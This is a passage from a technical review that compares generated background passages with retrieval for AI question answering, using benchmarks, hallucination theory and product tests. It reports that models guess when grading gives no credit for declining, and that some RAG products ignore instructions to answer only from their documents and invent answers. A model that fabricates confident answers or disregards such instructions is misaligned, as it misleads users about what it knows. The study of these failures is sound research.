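| Llama 3 (8 billion) | None | 60.6% | 55.7% | 69.8% |
| | Generated | 63.1% | 56.2% | 68.9% |

Generated passages helped Llama 2 far more than retrieved ones did. But whereas InstructGPT read its own writing, these smaller general models read passages written by a larger, specialist model, so some of the gain comes from adding a second model. The gain from the generated passages shrinks as the readers improve, from an average of 11.7 points for Llama 2 to 0.7 for Llama 3, and on the MMLU questions Llama 3 did slightly worse with the passages than without them. Frisoni and colleagues gave no retrieval scores for Phi-3-mini or Llama 3.

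Other parts of the design also favour generation. PMC-LLaMA's training included the training questions of MedQA and MedMCQA. It also saw the answer options when writing three of its five passages, so it could discuss each candidate in turn. The retrieved passages came from Wikipedia, which is a weak source for clinical exams. They added only 0.3 points to Llama 2's score on MedQA, which suggests that the search rarely found what the question needed.

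A trained reader with 250 million parameters, given generated passages, outscored an earlier retrieval system on two of three tests. The earlier system, VOD, had 220 million parameters and retrieved passages from MedWiki. The reader with generated passages scored 53.1% against VOD's 45.8% on MedQA and 59.9% against 56.8% on MMLU, but 52.1% against 58.3% on MedMCQA. MedMCQA questions are short and mostly test single facts, and Frisoni and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia suits such questions better.

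Another test used a reranker, a model that sorts passages by relevance to a question, to measure passage quality directly. It ranked a generated passage first for 91% of MedQA questions, 98% of MedMCQA questions and 96% of MMLU questions. This is weaker evidence of quality than it looks. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that text from language models is more predictable than human text and uses rarer words, and that neural retrievers tend to score passages with those traits higher. Rerankers differ from retrievers, but they learn from similar data and may well share the bias.

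In a second check, GPT-4 Turbo judged the passages for 150 MedQA questions that Zephyr had answered correctly with each source. It found support for the right answer in the generated passages 93.4% of the time and in the retrieved ones 76.2% of the time. The check did not test whether the rest of each passage was true, which matters more in medical practice than on an exam.

Retrieval does much better with a source that fits the questions. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about public health and gave them passages of public-health guidance. Several of the models matched or beat 92.5%, the best score for direct answering, set by GPT-4.5. All but the smallest, Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, beat the 88% scored by people who could do a quick web search. The comparison doesn't include generated background, but it shows how much the Wikipedia-only baseline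 may have held retrieval back in the MedGENIE experiments.

### How fair the standard tests are

Using a fixed copy of Wikipedia from December 2018 helps retrieval on Natural Questions, because the accepted answers come from the same version. It probably hurts retrieval on other tests, such as TriviaQA, whose quiz questions were not written with Wikipedia in mind. When Yu and colleagues replaced DPR's Wikipedia passages with Google results, FiD's TriviaQA score rose from 66.3% to 70.1%, which removed most of the generated passages' lead.

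Yu and colleagues also chose to give FiD only ten passages, because reading 100 took too much memory and training time and generating 100 would have been slow and expensive. For a smaller FiD with 770 million parameters, going from ten retrieved passages to 100 raised accuracy from 61.9% to 67.6% on TriviaQA and from 46.7% to 51.4% on Natural Questions. Ten generated passages gave the same model 70.2% and 43.5%. Retrieving 100 passages therefore closed more than half of the gap on TriviaQA and widened retrieval's lead on Natural Questions. Current models can take 100 short passages in one prompt, so limiting retrieval to ten is artificial today.

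Retrievers have also improved, and none of these comparisons used the hybrid or repeated searches that are now common. Even one added step can make a large difference. When Abdallah and colleagues had a language model re-sort the passages that BM25 found, the share of Natural Questions with an answer in the top passage rose from 22.1% to 49.0%. Re-sorting raised the share from 50.2% to 54.9% for MSS-DPR and from 45.8% to 51.0% for generated passages. On WebQuestions, generated passages stayed ahead after re-sorting, with 55.7% against 49.6% for MSS-DPR.

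The test questions favour generated passages. Some came from Google's autocomplete, which suggests questions that many people type, and others from quiz writers, who choose facts that at least some players will know. Web text repeats such facts often, so a large model has probably stored them. WebQuestions dates from 2013, TriviaQA from 2017 and Natural Questions from 2019. Their answers were online before InstructGPT was trained, so the models had probably read some of the test questions together with their answers. Direct answering benefits from this too, so the exposure distorts the comparison of generated passages with retrieved ones more than the comparison with direct answering.

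None of the three test sets covers recent or private facts, where generated background is weakest. Frisoni and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own system, which writes a passage for any question, even when it lacks the relevant knowledge.

### Tests on newer models

The newest direct comparison uses a small model from 2024. Du, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Semantic Gaps in RAG through Generated Context Knowledge Fusion*, took Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and trained it on the training questions of each set to prefer writing passages that contain an accepted answer. The trained model then served as the reader. With generated passages alone it scored 67.5% on TriviaQA, 50.3% on Natural Questions and 41.6% on WebQuestions. With retrieved passages alone it scored 62.2%, 48.6% and 48.3%. (Combining both kinds of passage beat either one alone.)

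Generated passages therefore did better than retrieved ones on Natural Questions and worse on WebQuestions, the opposite of what Yu and colleagues found with FiD. Only the lead over Wikipedia retrievers on TriviaQA has held up across the experiments by Yu, Abdallah, Du and their colleagues. Results on the other two sets seem to depend on the reader and the retriever. Du and colleagues also acknowledge that their training method rewards a passage for containing the right string even if what it says is wrong.

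Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SSRL*, went further and had models imitate a whole search session. The model writes a query, then writes the "search results" itself, and repeats this until it gives an answer, all without access to a search engine. Fan and colleagues sampled up to 1,024 answers per question and scored them with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right:

pass@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k) ]

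K is the number of answers sampled for a question, c is the number that are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the K are all wrong. For example, if one of eight sampled answers is right, pass@1 is 12.5%, pass@4 is 50% and pass@8 is 100%.

On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters gave at least one right answer in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024) on 81.2% of questions, and the version with 70 billion did so on 81.4%. A user would still need a way to pick the right answer out of the 1,024, and Fan and colleagues found that voting did not reliably do this. They also found that small models scored above o1's 10% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web research questions, but that result compares many guesses from the small models with a single answer from o1.

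Fan and colleagues then trained models on these imitation searches, rewarding correct format and correct answers. They report that the trained models beat Search-R1 and ZeroSearch, two earlier systems that they class as search-based. If that holds up, a small model can learn to answer better from its own weights than some systems trained with search. The tests used small open models and mostly older question sets.

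No published test appears to compare generate-then-read with strong retrieval on a frontier model of 2026. The nearest is Ren and colleagues' 2023 experiment with GPT-4, in which retrieved passages helped and generated ones did not. A new test would also need a different baseline, because InstructGPT answered directly in a few words, while current models often write out their thinking first. Calderon and colleagues found that this thinking brings out many facts that a model has stored but cannot otherwise recall, so it may already provide much of what a separate background passage used to add. A fair test would therefore need to run each condition with thinking on and off.

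## How often is generated background false, and which facts are most at risk?

A passage with mistakes can still lead a reader model to the right answer, so the accuracy scores above don't show how much generated background is false. In *Beyond Factuality*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023) checked generated passages directly, for 500 questions from Natural Questions and 500 turns of conversation from Wizard of Wikipedia.

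The study compared passages that a retriever, DPR, found in Wikipedia with passages written by three language models. These were ChatGPT, Google's FLAN-T5 with 11 billion parameters, and Meta's LLaMA with 65 billion, a base model not trained to follow instructions. A model then answered each question, or replied to each remark, with the passage in its prompt. The study therefore compares generate-then-read with RAG, but it did not test models answering directly, without a passage.

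### Six measures of a passage

Software scored every passage. Four of the measures concern the text itself, and the last two concern its effect on the answer:

- **Factuality** is whether outside evidence supports the passage.
- **Relevance** is how well the passage matches the question, according to a ranking model that learned from Bing searches that people had labelled.
- **Coherence** is whether the sentences read naturally and follow from one another.
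- **Informativeness** is how much the passage would surprise GPT-2, an older language model. A falsehood can score well here. As the capital of the United States, "Chicago" is more informative than "Washington".
- **Helpfulness** is how much more likely the passage makes the correct answer, compared with passages picked at random. A score of 0 means it is no better than a random passage.
- **Validity** is whether the final answer is right. A model compares its meaning with the accepted answer, so "PRC" can count as a match for "China", which exact match would reject.

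To score factuality, the system takes each sentence and searches for the most relevant evidence, mainly in Wikipedia. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one text follows from another, then decides whether the evidence supports the sentence, contradicts it or does neither. Each sentence keeps the score from its best piece of evidence. In the version that Chen and colleagues spell out, the whole passage gets the score of its worst sentence:

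factuality(passage) = min over sentences [ max over evidence of support(sentence, evidence) ]

In an invented example, a passage whose three sentences score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.10 gets 0.10. The method also allows averaging the sentence scores, which would give this passage about 0.69.

Three people also rated 400 samples by hand. The factuality score agreed with their ratings at 0.63 to 0.66, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The best rival measure reached 0.51. The factuality score is good enough to compare sources of background, but its individual verdicts will often be wrong.

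### What the passages scored

Here are the zero-shot results. The coherence column shows how well the sentences follow from one another.

| Task | Background | Consistent with evidence | Unverifiable | Refuted | Relevance | Coherence | Informativeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Retrieved, DPR | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.0% | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 36.9% |
| | LLaMA | 94.2% | 4.8% | 1.0% | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 42.0% |
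| | ChatGPT | 83.6% | 13.6% | 2.8% | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 43.4% |
| | FLAN-T5 | 58.4% | 27.8% | 13.8% | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 32.5% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Retrieved, DPR | 92.0% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 61.5% |
| | LLaMA | 89.5% | 8.9% | 1.7% | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 63.5% |
| | ChatGPT | 88.5% | 10.4% | 1.1% | 0.53 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 59.8% |
| | FLAN-T5 | 77.9% | 17.3% | 4.8% | 0.38 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 57.0% |

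DPR's 97.8% was almost guaranteed, because its passages come from Wikipedia and so does most of the evidence. DPR's results are more useful as a check on the scoring. On Wizard of Wikipedia, the system marked 2.9% of DPR's passages as refuted, even though they were copied from Wikipedia. The refuted shares for LLaMA and ChatGPT, between 1% and 3%, are no higher, so they could be mostly noise.

The system could not refute most of the generated passages that it failed to confirm. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT's share of false passages could be as low as about 3% or as high as 16%, depending on how many of the unverifiable ones are false. Some are probably true but missing from Wikipedia. For FLAN-T5 the range is 14% to 42%, and even the low end is bad. Chen and colleagues also tried several prompts for each model and reported the best result, so a user's first attempt would probably do a little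 worse.

Adding worked examples to the prompt mostly lowered factuality. LLaMA's share of consistent passages on Natural Questions fell from 94.2% to 89.0%, though ChatGPT's rose from 83.6% to 86.1%. On Wizard of Wikipedia, all three models got worse by one to four points. Chen and colleagues think factuality fell because the example passages were long, which led the models to write longer passages with more room for mistakes.

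### Why small errors often don't spoil the answer

On Natural Questions, passages generated by ChatGPT were less factual than passages retrieved by DPR but led to more correct answers, 43.4% against 36.9%. Chen and colleagues explain this with examples. Asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a passage that correctly names Billy Hill but makes mistakes about who recorded it. The name was enough for the reader model to answer correctly. FLAN-T5's passage credited Irving Berlin, and the answer was wrong. For a question about what to call rain or snow with a high concentration of acids, DPR retrieved an accurate but unhelpful passage about ice pellets, and the model wrongly answered "icy rain".

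From this they conclude that relevance and coherence matter more than small factual mistakes, but their correlations support a narrower claim. Among DPR's passages on Natural Questions, the more relevant ones led to more correct answers (a correlation of 0.19), while factuality made no detectable difference (0.04). Among the generated passages, the more factual ones led to more correct answers (0.15), and relevance made no detectable difference (−0.02). This is probably because nearly all retrieved passages are true and nearly all generated ones are on topic, so retrieved passages differ mainly in relevance and generated ones in factuality. Factuality therefore matters to anyone who has already decided to use generated background.

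The advantage of generated passages over retrieved ones is also limited. On Wizard of Wikipedia, only LLaMA's passages led to more factual replies than DPR's did. DPR was trained to match questions to passages, so it did badly at finding passages for conversational remarks (a relevance of 0.09). A retriever suited to conversation would do better.

### When people read the passage itself

The finding about small mistakes does not carry over to encyclopedia entries, briefings or report introductions, which a model also writes from memory but whose accuracy does not depend on a single fact. Mistakes about who recorded "The Glory of Love" do no harm when the question is who wrote it, but they would be errors in an article about the song. For long-form writing like this, the relevant column is the share of passages consistent with the evidence.

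Longer passages are more likely to contain errors. Chen and colleagues found that LLaMA's error rate rose with the number of sentences it wrote. Some of that rise is expected because each added sentence is another chance for error. If each sentence has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a passage of five sentences is free of errors 95% of the time, one of 20 sentences 82% of the time and one of 100 sentences 37% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, since a passage about an obscure subject will have several. More long passages would then be free of errors than this calculation suggests, and the rest would contain more errors each.

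The errors also tend to fall on details that people copy out. Chen and colleagues marked mistakes by hand and found many in numbers and times, along with invented people, identities and places, especially in lists of similar items.

They suggest asking for short passages. They also had ChatGPT write five passages and kept the one with the best weighted score for factuality, relevance, coherence and informativeness. This raised helpfulness from 0.15 to 0.21, but the share of correct final answers rose only from 43.5% to 44.3%. Using the scores to choose better worked examples for the prompt raised ChatGPT's factuality from 85.8% to 87.7%.

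### Why models state things that are false

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give the most developed explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, which is narrower than the unsupported text that Chen and colleagues counted. Their running example is Adam Kalai's birthday, which is in autumn. They asked DeepSeek-V3 to give the date only if it knew it, and in three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January.

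Part of the explanation concerns pretraining, and it works by turning writing into a yes/no test. Suppose someone shows a model a mixture of texts, half of them true and half randomly chosen errors, and asks which are which. Any language model can take this test, since one can count a text as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a fixed cut-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that does badly on the test must also write falsehoods:

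error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − V/E − δ

V is the number of acceptable responses to a question, E is the number of plausible wrong ones, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For a birthday, V is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and E is 364. If a model has no information about a person and does no better than chance on the test, its error rate on the test is 0.5. Ignoring δ, the formula then gives 2 × 0.5 − 2/364, so the model is wrong about the birthday at least 99% of the time.

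How many facts are like this? Kalai and colleagues use an idea of Alan Turing's. To estimate how likely the next observation is to be something new, count how many of the observations so far are of things seen exactly once. A birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can expect to meet more new ones. In the same way, the share of training facts that appear only once, which they call the singleton rate (sr), indicates how much of the subject the training text has missed. With N training examples, they show that with at least 99% probability

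error rate ≥ sr − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once and N is a billion, the correction terms each subtract about half a percentage point, and the model's error rate is at least 19% minus δ. The theorem also includes an upper bound, which shows that some training method achieves an error rate very close to sr. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, has a similar bound, but it doesn't account for prompts or for models that decline to answer.

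This doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound applies to well-calibrated base models, meaning models with no training after pretraining, and to facts with no pattern behind them. It also assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, but real text contains many, and models repeat some of them.

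### The rule for when to answer

Later training could teach a model to decline when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess because of how they are graded. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including MMLU-Pro, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, nine give no credit for "I don't know". On those tests a wrong guess scores no worse than "I don't know", and even a blind guess at a birthday is right once in 365 times. A developer who trains a model to score well will therefore train it to guess.

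A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and declining earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k = p(1 + k) − k

This is at least zero, and so at least as good as declining, only when

p ≥ k/(k + 1)

With no penalty (k = 0) the threshold is zero and the model should always guess. With k = 1 it should answer when it is at least 50% sure, with k = 3 when it is 75% sure, and with k = 9 when it is 90% sure. The blind guess at a birthday now costs 0.99 points on average when k = 1. Kalai and colleagues start from the other end. They pick a threshold t and set the penalty at t/(1 − t), which is the same rule. (For t = 0.75 they print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.)

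They propose stating the threshold in every benchmark's instructions, so that a model can adapt to it. Prompts that ask for background should probably state one too. "Generate a background document to answer the given question" doesn't give the model the option to decline, so a model that follows the instruction writes a passage whether p is 95% or 5%. A threshold would work only as well as the model's estimate of p. Base models are often well calibrated, but further training can make their calibration worse. OpenAI's published plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions show good calibration before reinforcement learning and worse calibration after it.

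### Obscure facts

According to both the theory and the experiments, the facts most at risk are long-tail facts, which appear rarely in training text. Einstein's birthday appears in thousands of documents and large models seldom get it wrong, while a private citizen's may appear once, in an obituary. Chen and colleagues sorted the topics in Wizard of Wikipedia by their Wikipedia page views from 2015 to 2021 and found that LLaMA's passages were less reliable on topics with fewer views. This is direct evidence about generated background, whereas most other work on popularity tests models' answers to questions.

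In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) tested models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions, and measured the popularity of each question's subject by Wikipedia page views. Models answered far more accurately about popular subjects. Larger models improved on these subjects but hardly at all on obscure ones.

Page views are only a proxy for what was in a model's training data. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. Models answered more accurately when there were more such documents, and the researchers found evidence that this relationship is causal.

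Model size may matter more than these early studies suggest, because the strongest models Calderon and colleagues tested had stored nearly all of the Wikipedia facts in their sample. That finding doesn't cover obscure facts from sources such as parish newsletters.

### Recent, changing and private facts

Recent events are missing from a model's weights, but facts that change are a harder problem. A company's former chief executive may be named in thousands of training documents and the successor in none. The model would then give the old name with high confidence, so the k/(k + 1) rule would not help. Repetition in training text, which Kalai and colleagues' argument treats as a sign of safety, would be misleading here. An answer can become outdated within a few years, as Yu and colleagues' Instagram question showed.

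Standard tests of a model's memory avoid questions whose answers go out of date. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of benchmarks from Google DeepMind, includes FACTS Parametric, which keeps only questions whose answers never change or that name a date, such as who was president of the United States in 1995. This keeps the answer key correct for years, but the scores don't measure how often a model repeats outdated facts.

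A model should nearly always decline to supply private facts, such as the terms of a contract or a patient's blood pressure, and one that writes a passage anyway is probably inventing them. Public benchmarks can't measure this well either, because their questions need answers that people can look up. A question about Kalai's birthday is about as close as a public test gets to asking for a private fact, and DeepSeek-V3 guessed the date despite being told to answer only if it knew.

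### Numbers, dates and titles

Numerical facts are risky because they have many plausible wrong answers and usually follow no pattern. A model that guesses at a yes/no question will be right about half the time, but one that guesses a birthday will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and one that guesses a population to the nearest thousand will do worse still. In Kalai and colleagues' formulas, having more plausible wrong answers (a larger E) makes the correction terms smaller and the minimum error rate higher. This applies to numbers the model has to remember, not to those it can work out. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning can correctly count the letters in a word that a model answering immediately gets wrong.

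Bibliographic details have the same weakness, and false ones are more convincing because titles follow conventions. Kalai and colleagues asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a different title and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The dissertation dates from 2001, and all three titles were wrong, although they sound like dissertations in his field. Models are more likely to get the details of a well-known paper right, since many other papers cite it in the same form. Invented references cause most trouble when a reader relies on them to check a claim.

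### Tests of memory

Three benchmarks are now the main tests of models' parametric knowledge. All three use short questions answered without search, so they don't measure how accurate a whole passage would be.

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, because models had become too good at TriviaQA and Natural Questions for those sets to tell them apart. GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50% on the new questions. SimpleQA had faults, including wrong reference answers and an uneven choice of topics, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cut it to 1,000 cleaned questions and improved the instructions for the model that grades the answers.

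FACTS Parametric starts from subjects that many users show interest in, requires that a Wikipedia page support every answer, and discards the questions that models find easy. Models have almost certainly been trained on those pages, so the benchmark is a fair test of recall. But because it leaves out easy questions, a score of 60% would not imply that models get 40% of ordinary questions wrong. SimpleQA's questions were also meant to be hard for the models of 2024.

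AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, is the benchmark with the clearest recent results. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. Version 1.1, from October 2026, keeps 3,000 questions after dropping those that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis gives each model one attempt per question and no tools.

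### Gemini 4 Carbon's 4.2%

In November 2026 Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's model "hallucinates 4.2% of the time" on this benchmark. The number is right but the description is not. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, with the lowest hallucination rate of any model, rounded to 4%. It calculates the rate like this:

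hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among questions the model did not answer correctly, so 4.2% means that in about 96 of 100 such cases it declined or got part of the answer. The share of all questions it gets wrong is smaller. Voss reports that Carbon answers at least 45% of questions correctly, which leaves at most 55%. Since 4.2% of 55% is 2.3%, Carbon gave at most about 70 wrong answers to the 3,000 questions.

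The same definition makes other models look worse than they are. In November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave a hallucination rate of 88% for that model. Its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was 13. Together, the two figures imply that it got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong. That is still a poor record, since it hardly ever declined to answer.

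A low rate doesn't prove that a model is good, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model that presumably declines nearly every question, is third on Artificial Analysis's list with 8%.

The net score gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining, which is the rule above with k = 1. Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum reasoning setting, has the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%. The difference is the share of all questions it got wrong, about 12%, which is at least five times Carbon's share. It scores higher than Carbon because it answers many more questions correctly.

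Which model is better therefore depends on the penalty for a mistake. With a penalty of k = 4, which suits a user who wants answers only when the model is at least 80% sure, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 4 × 12 = 31, and Gemini 4 Carbon would score at least 45 − 4 × 2.3 = 36. Neither model's instructions stated that penalty, so both might score higher if they did.

Models have improved quickly over the past year. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the best models, led by Claude 4.1 Opus, scored only slightly above zero. By the spring of 2026, the highest accuracy was 57%, from GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, from Grok 4.20. The current bests, 79% accuracy and a 4% hallucination rate, come from a harder set of questions, so they understate the improvement. The models are probably not just remembering published questions,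 since the 86 models tested at the launch of version 1.1 did about equally well on the public questions and the private ones.

Grading has also begun to change in the way Kalai and colleagues wanted. Artificial Analysis's overall index of model quality now counts the hallucination rate separately, with half the weight of accuracy, so models are penalized for wrong guesses. Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the higher index score of Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in September, partly to fewer hallucinations.

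How much of this applies to generated background is uncertain. Chen and colleagues' passages came from models of 2022 and 2023, and a current model would almost certainly write more accurate ones. But much of Carbon's low rate comes from declining to answer, and the usual prompt for a background passage doesn't offer that choice. A generate-then-read system gets this benefit only if it lets the model decline, and it then needs another source for the fact.

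## How much does retrieval reduce errors, and what errors does it add?

When the outside collection contains the answer, retrieval prevents most of the mistakes that a model makes from memory. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial RAG products and GPT-5.4 without retrieval on 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified, running each question three times on each system. The products were OpenAI's file search with GPT-5.4, Google's File Search with Gemini 3 Flash, and CustomGPT.ai with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model without retrieval wrote no background passage before answering, so the results compare RAG with direct answering.

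Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google graded the answers without being told which system had written them, and all three agreed on 98.9% of the grades.

| System | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct answering | 28.6% | 16.0% | 55.4% |
| OpenAI file search (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Google File Search | 96.8% | 0.2% | 3.0% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 2.3% |

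Wrong answers fell from over 55% to 2–3%. The cleanest comparison is between the top two rows, which show the same model with and without documents. Its accuracy was 66 points higher with documents.

### Why the gain is usually smaller

The researchers built the collection by finding one web document for each question, and 98.2% of the documents contained the answer. Each product therefore only had to find one document among a thousand. A firm's own files usually contain many more documents, include several versions of the same text and don't cover everything that staff ask about, so retrieval would do worse there.

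Other choices lowered the score for direct answering. Do Rosario and colleagues turned reasoning off where they could and set it to the minimum elsewhere. This probably hurt the model without documents most, because reasoning helps models recall stored facts, as Calderon and colleagues found, and the products had little room to improve. SimpleQA's questions were also meant to be hard to answer from memory. A generated background passage might have helped the model recall some more facts, but no system in the study wrote one, so the 66-point gap probably overstates retrieval's lead over generate-then-read.

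All three of the study's researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which benefits if RAG looks much better than answering from memory. The company also benefits from the study's main score, which takes off four points for a wrong answer and none for declining to answer, because its product declined most often. Even so, CustomGPT.ai came last of the three products on that score and on accuracy, and the team published its logs so that others can recompute the results.

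An independent study, *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, 2026), found a smaller but still large gain. It used a language model to turn cited sentences from 2,000 Wikipedia articles of 2024 and 2025 into questions, with the cited web pages as the collection for retrieval. With medium reasoning, GPT-5 correctly answered 39.4% of the single-fact questions without retrieval and 83.5% with five retrieved documents. On questions that chain two facts together, its accuracy rose from 29.0% to 71.0%. Some of the events were probably too recent for the models' training data, which lowers the scores without retrieval.

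Retrieval also brought the models' scores closer together. On single-fact questions, the eight models tested scored between 7.7% and 39.4% without documents and between 73.5% and 83.5% with them. Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model without documents, scored far higher with them than GPT-5 did without them.

### Questions that the documents could not answer

For 18 of the 1,000 questions in the CustomGPT.ai study, the web page that the researchers had collected turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions to test whether each product would decline to answer, as a product that answers only from its documents should. They asked each question three times, which gave 54 such trials per product.

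| Product | Answered anyway | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 6 |
| OpenAI file search | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 |
| Google File Search | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 33 |

Google's product answered nearly every time, although its prompt told it to rely on the documents and gave it wording for declining to answer. Thirty-three right answers are too many for blind guessing, so most of them must have come from the model's parametric knowledge. Some of the wrong answers could also come from misreading the page. Retrieval therefore doesn't stop a model from using its parametric knowledge, and it didn't in Lewis and colleagues' original RAG system either.

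With only eighteen questions, the difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI, three questions against four, could easily be chance, but Google's result is too far from theirs to be chance. CustomGPT.ai's product did not accept the instruction to decline, so its low rate is its normal behaviour, while the other two rates partly reflect the prompt.

Ordinary accuracy scores count an answer from memory as correct whenever it happens to be true. Answering from memory does little damage with public facts. With private documents such as contracts or medical records, the model has no correct answer in memory, and Do Rosario and colleagues expect the same behaviour to produce fabrications, though they did not test this.

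Many models invent an answer when the document they are given doesn't contain one. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), 17 of 35 models did this on more than a quarter of such questions about a text of 32,000 tokens (word pieces), and only seven did it on less than 10%. The rate was 1.2% for GLM 4.5 and 49.5% for the version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Size didn't explain the difference, since the 405-billion version of Llama 3.1 had a rate of 26.5% and the 8-billion version 40.0%. Most models invented more answers as the text got longer. Adding passages to the prompt raises the chance of including the right one, but for most models it probably also raises the chance of an invented answer when the right one is missing.

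### When search misses the right passage

A generated passage is nearly always about the question. A search can come back with the wrong documents, and what happens next depends on the model. Do and colleagues separated the cases in which search had put every document the question needed among the top five from those in which at least one was missing:

| Model | Search result | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
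|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | All documents found | 82.7% | 15.5% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5 | At least one missing | 55.4% | 18.1% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | All documents found | 71.8% | 26.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | At least one missing | 38.4% | 35.3% | 26.3% |

When search failed, GPT-5's accuracy fell 27 points, but it gave only slightly more wrong answers because it more often declined to answer. For GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason before answering, wrong answers rose nine points. GPT-5 still answered over half of the questions on which search failed correctly, either from memory or from other documents that contained the fact. Those questions may differ in difficulty from the rest, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the missing document.

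Searches can fail because the sources are in a different language from the question. Do and colleagues scored each search method from 0 to 100 by how near the top it ranked the right documents. BM25, which matches words, scored 75.6 when the questions and sources were both in English, but 13.4 when the sources were in another language and shared almost no words with the questions. A dense retriever from OpenAI fell only from 69.4 to 50.2. Re-sorting its results with another model raised those two scores to 82.8 and 67.9.

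Search probably fails sometimes even in a tiny collection. CustomGPT.ai declined to answer 289 times when the answer was somewhere in its thousand documents, and 258 of those replies carried no citation. According to do Rosario and colleagues, the missing citations mean that the search had returned nothing. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since a refusal may contain nothing that needs a citation, whatever the search returned.

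### Passages that are on topic but do not settle the question

Search ranks passages by how well they match a question, but a close match may not contain the answer. For example, a search for where Bob was born may return a passage saying that his mother was born in New York. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a set of passages sufficient if a plausible answer to the question follows from them. A false passage can be sufficient under this definition because it still supplies an answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro's judgements of sufficiency matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult cases.

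On Musique, a set of questions that each need two to four facts, models were more accurate overall when given passages, but they were also more likely to answer questions that the passages didn't resolve. The passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions, and models answered many of these anyway. With passages, the share of questions declined fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o, and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

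All these models date from 2024, and newer ones probably judge passages better. GPT-5 declined about a quarter of the time when search had missed a document. But this kind of error persists in current products. Do Rosario and colleagues counted 64 wrong answers from CustomGPT.ai and 70 from Google, excluding the 18 unanswerable questions, and nearly all had retrieved sources attached. They conclude that the usual mistake is to answer from sources that don't settle the question. This is weak evidence for Google's product, because it attached sources to practically every reply, right or wrong.

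An irrelevant passage does less harm when the right one is also in the prompt. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) gave small models five passages per question. When all five passages were known to belong to the question, the models got 56.9% of their attempted answers exactly right. When two were replaced with similar passages that lacked the answer, they got 54.9%.

Making a system decline whenever its passages are insufficient would be too strict. Joren and colleagues found that models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly, from memory, by guessing luckily on yes/no questions, or because the passages filled in one missing step. Systems did better when they combined the sufficiency judgement with the model's own estimate of its confidence and answered only when the combined score was high enough. The share of their answers that were correct rose by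 2–10%.

### Sources that disagree

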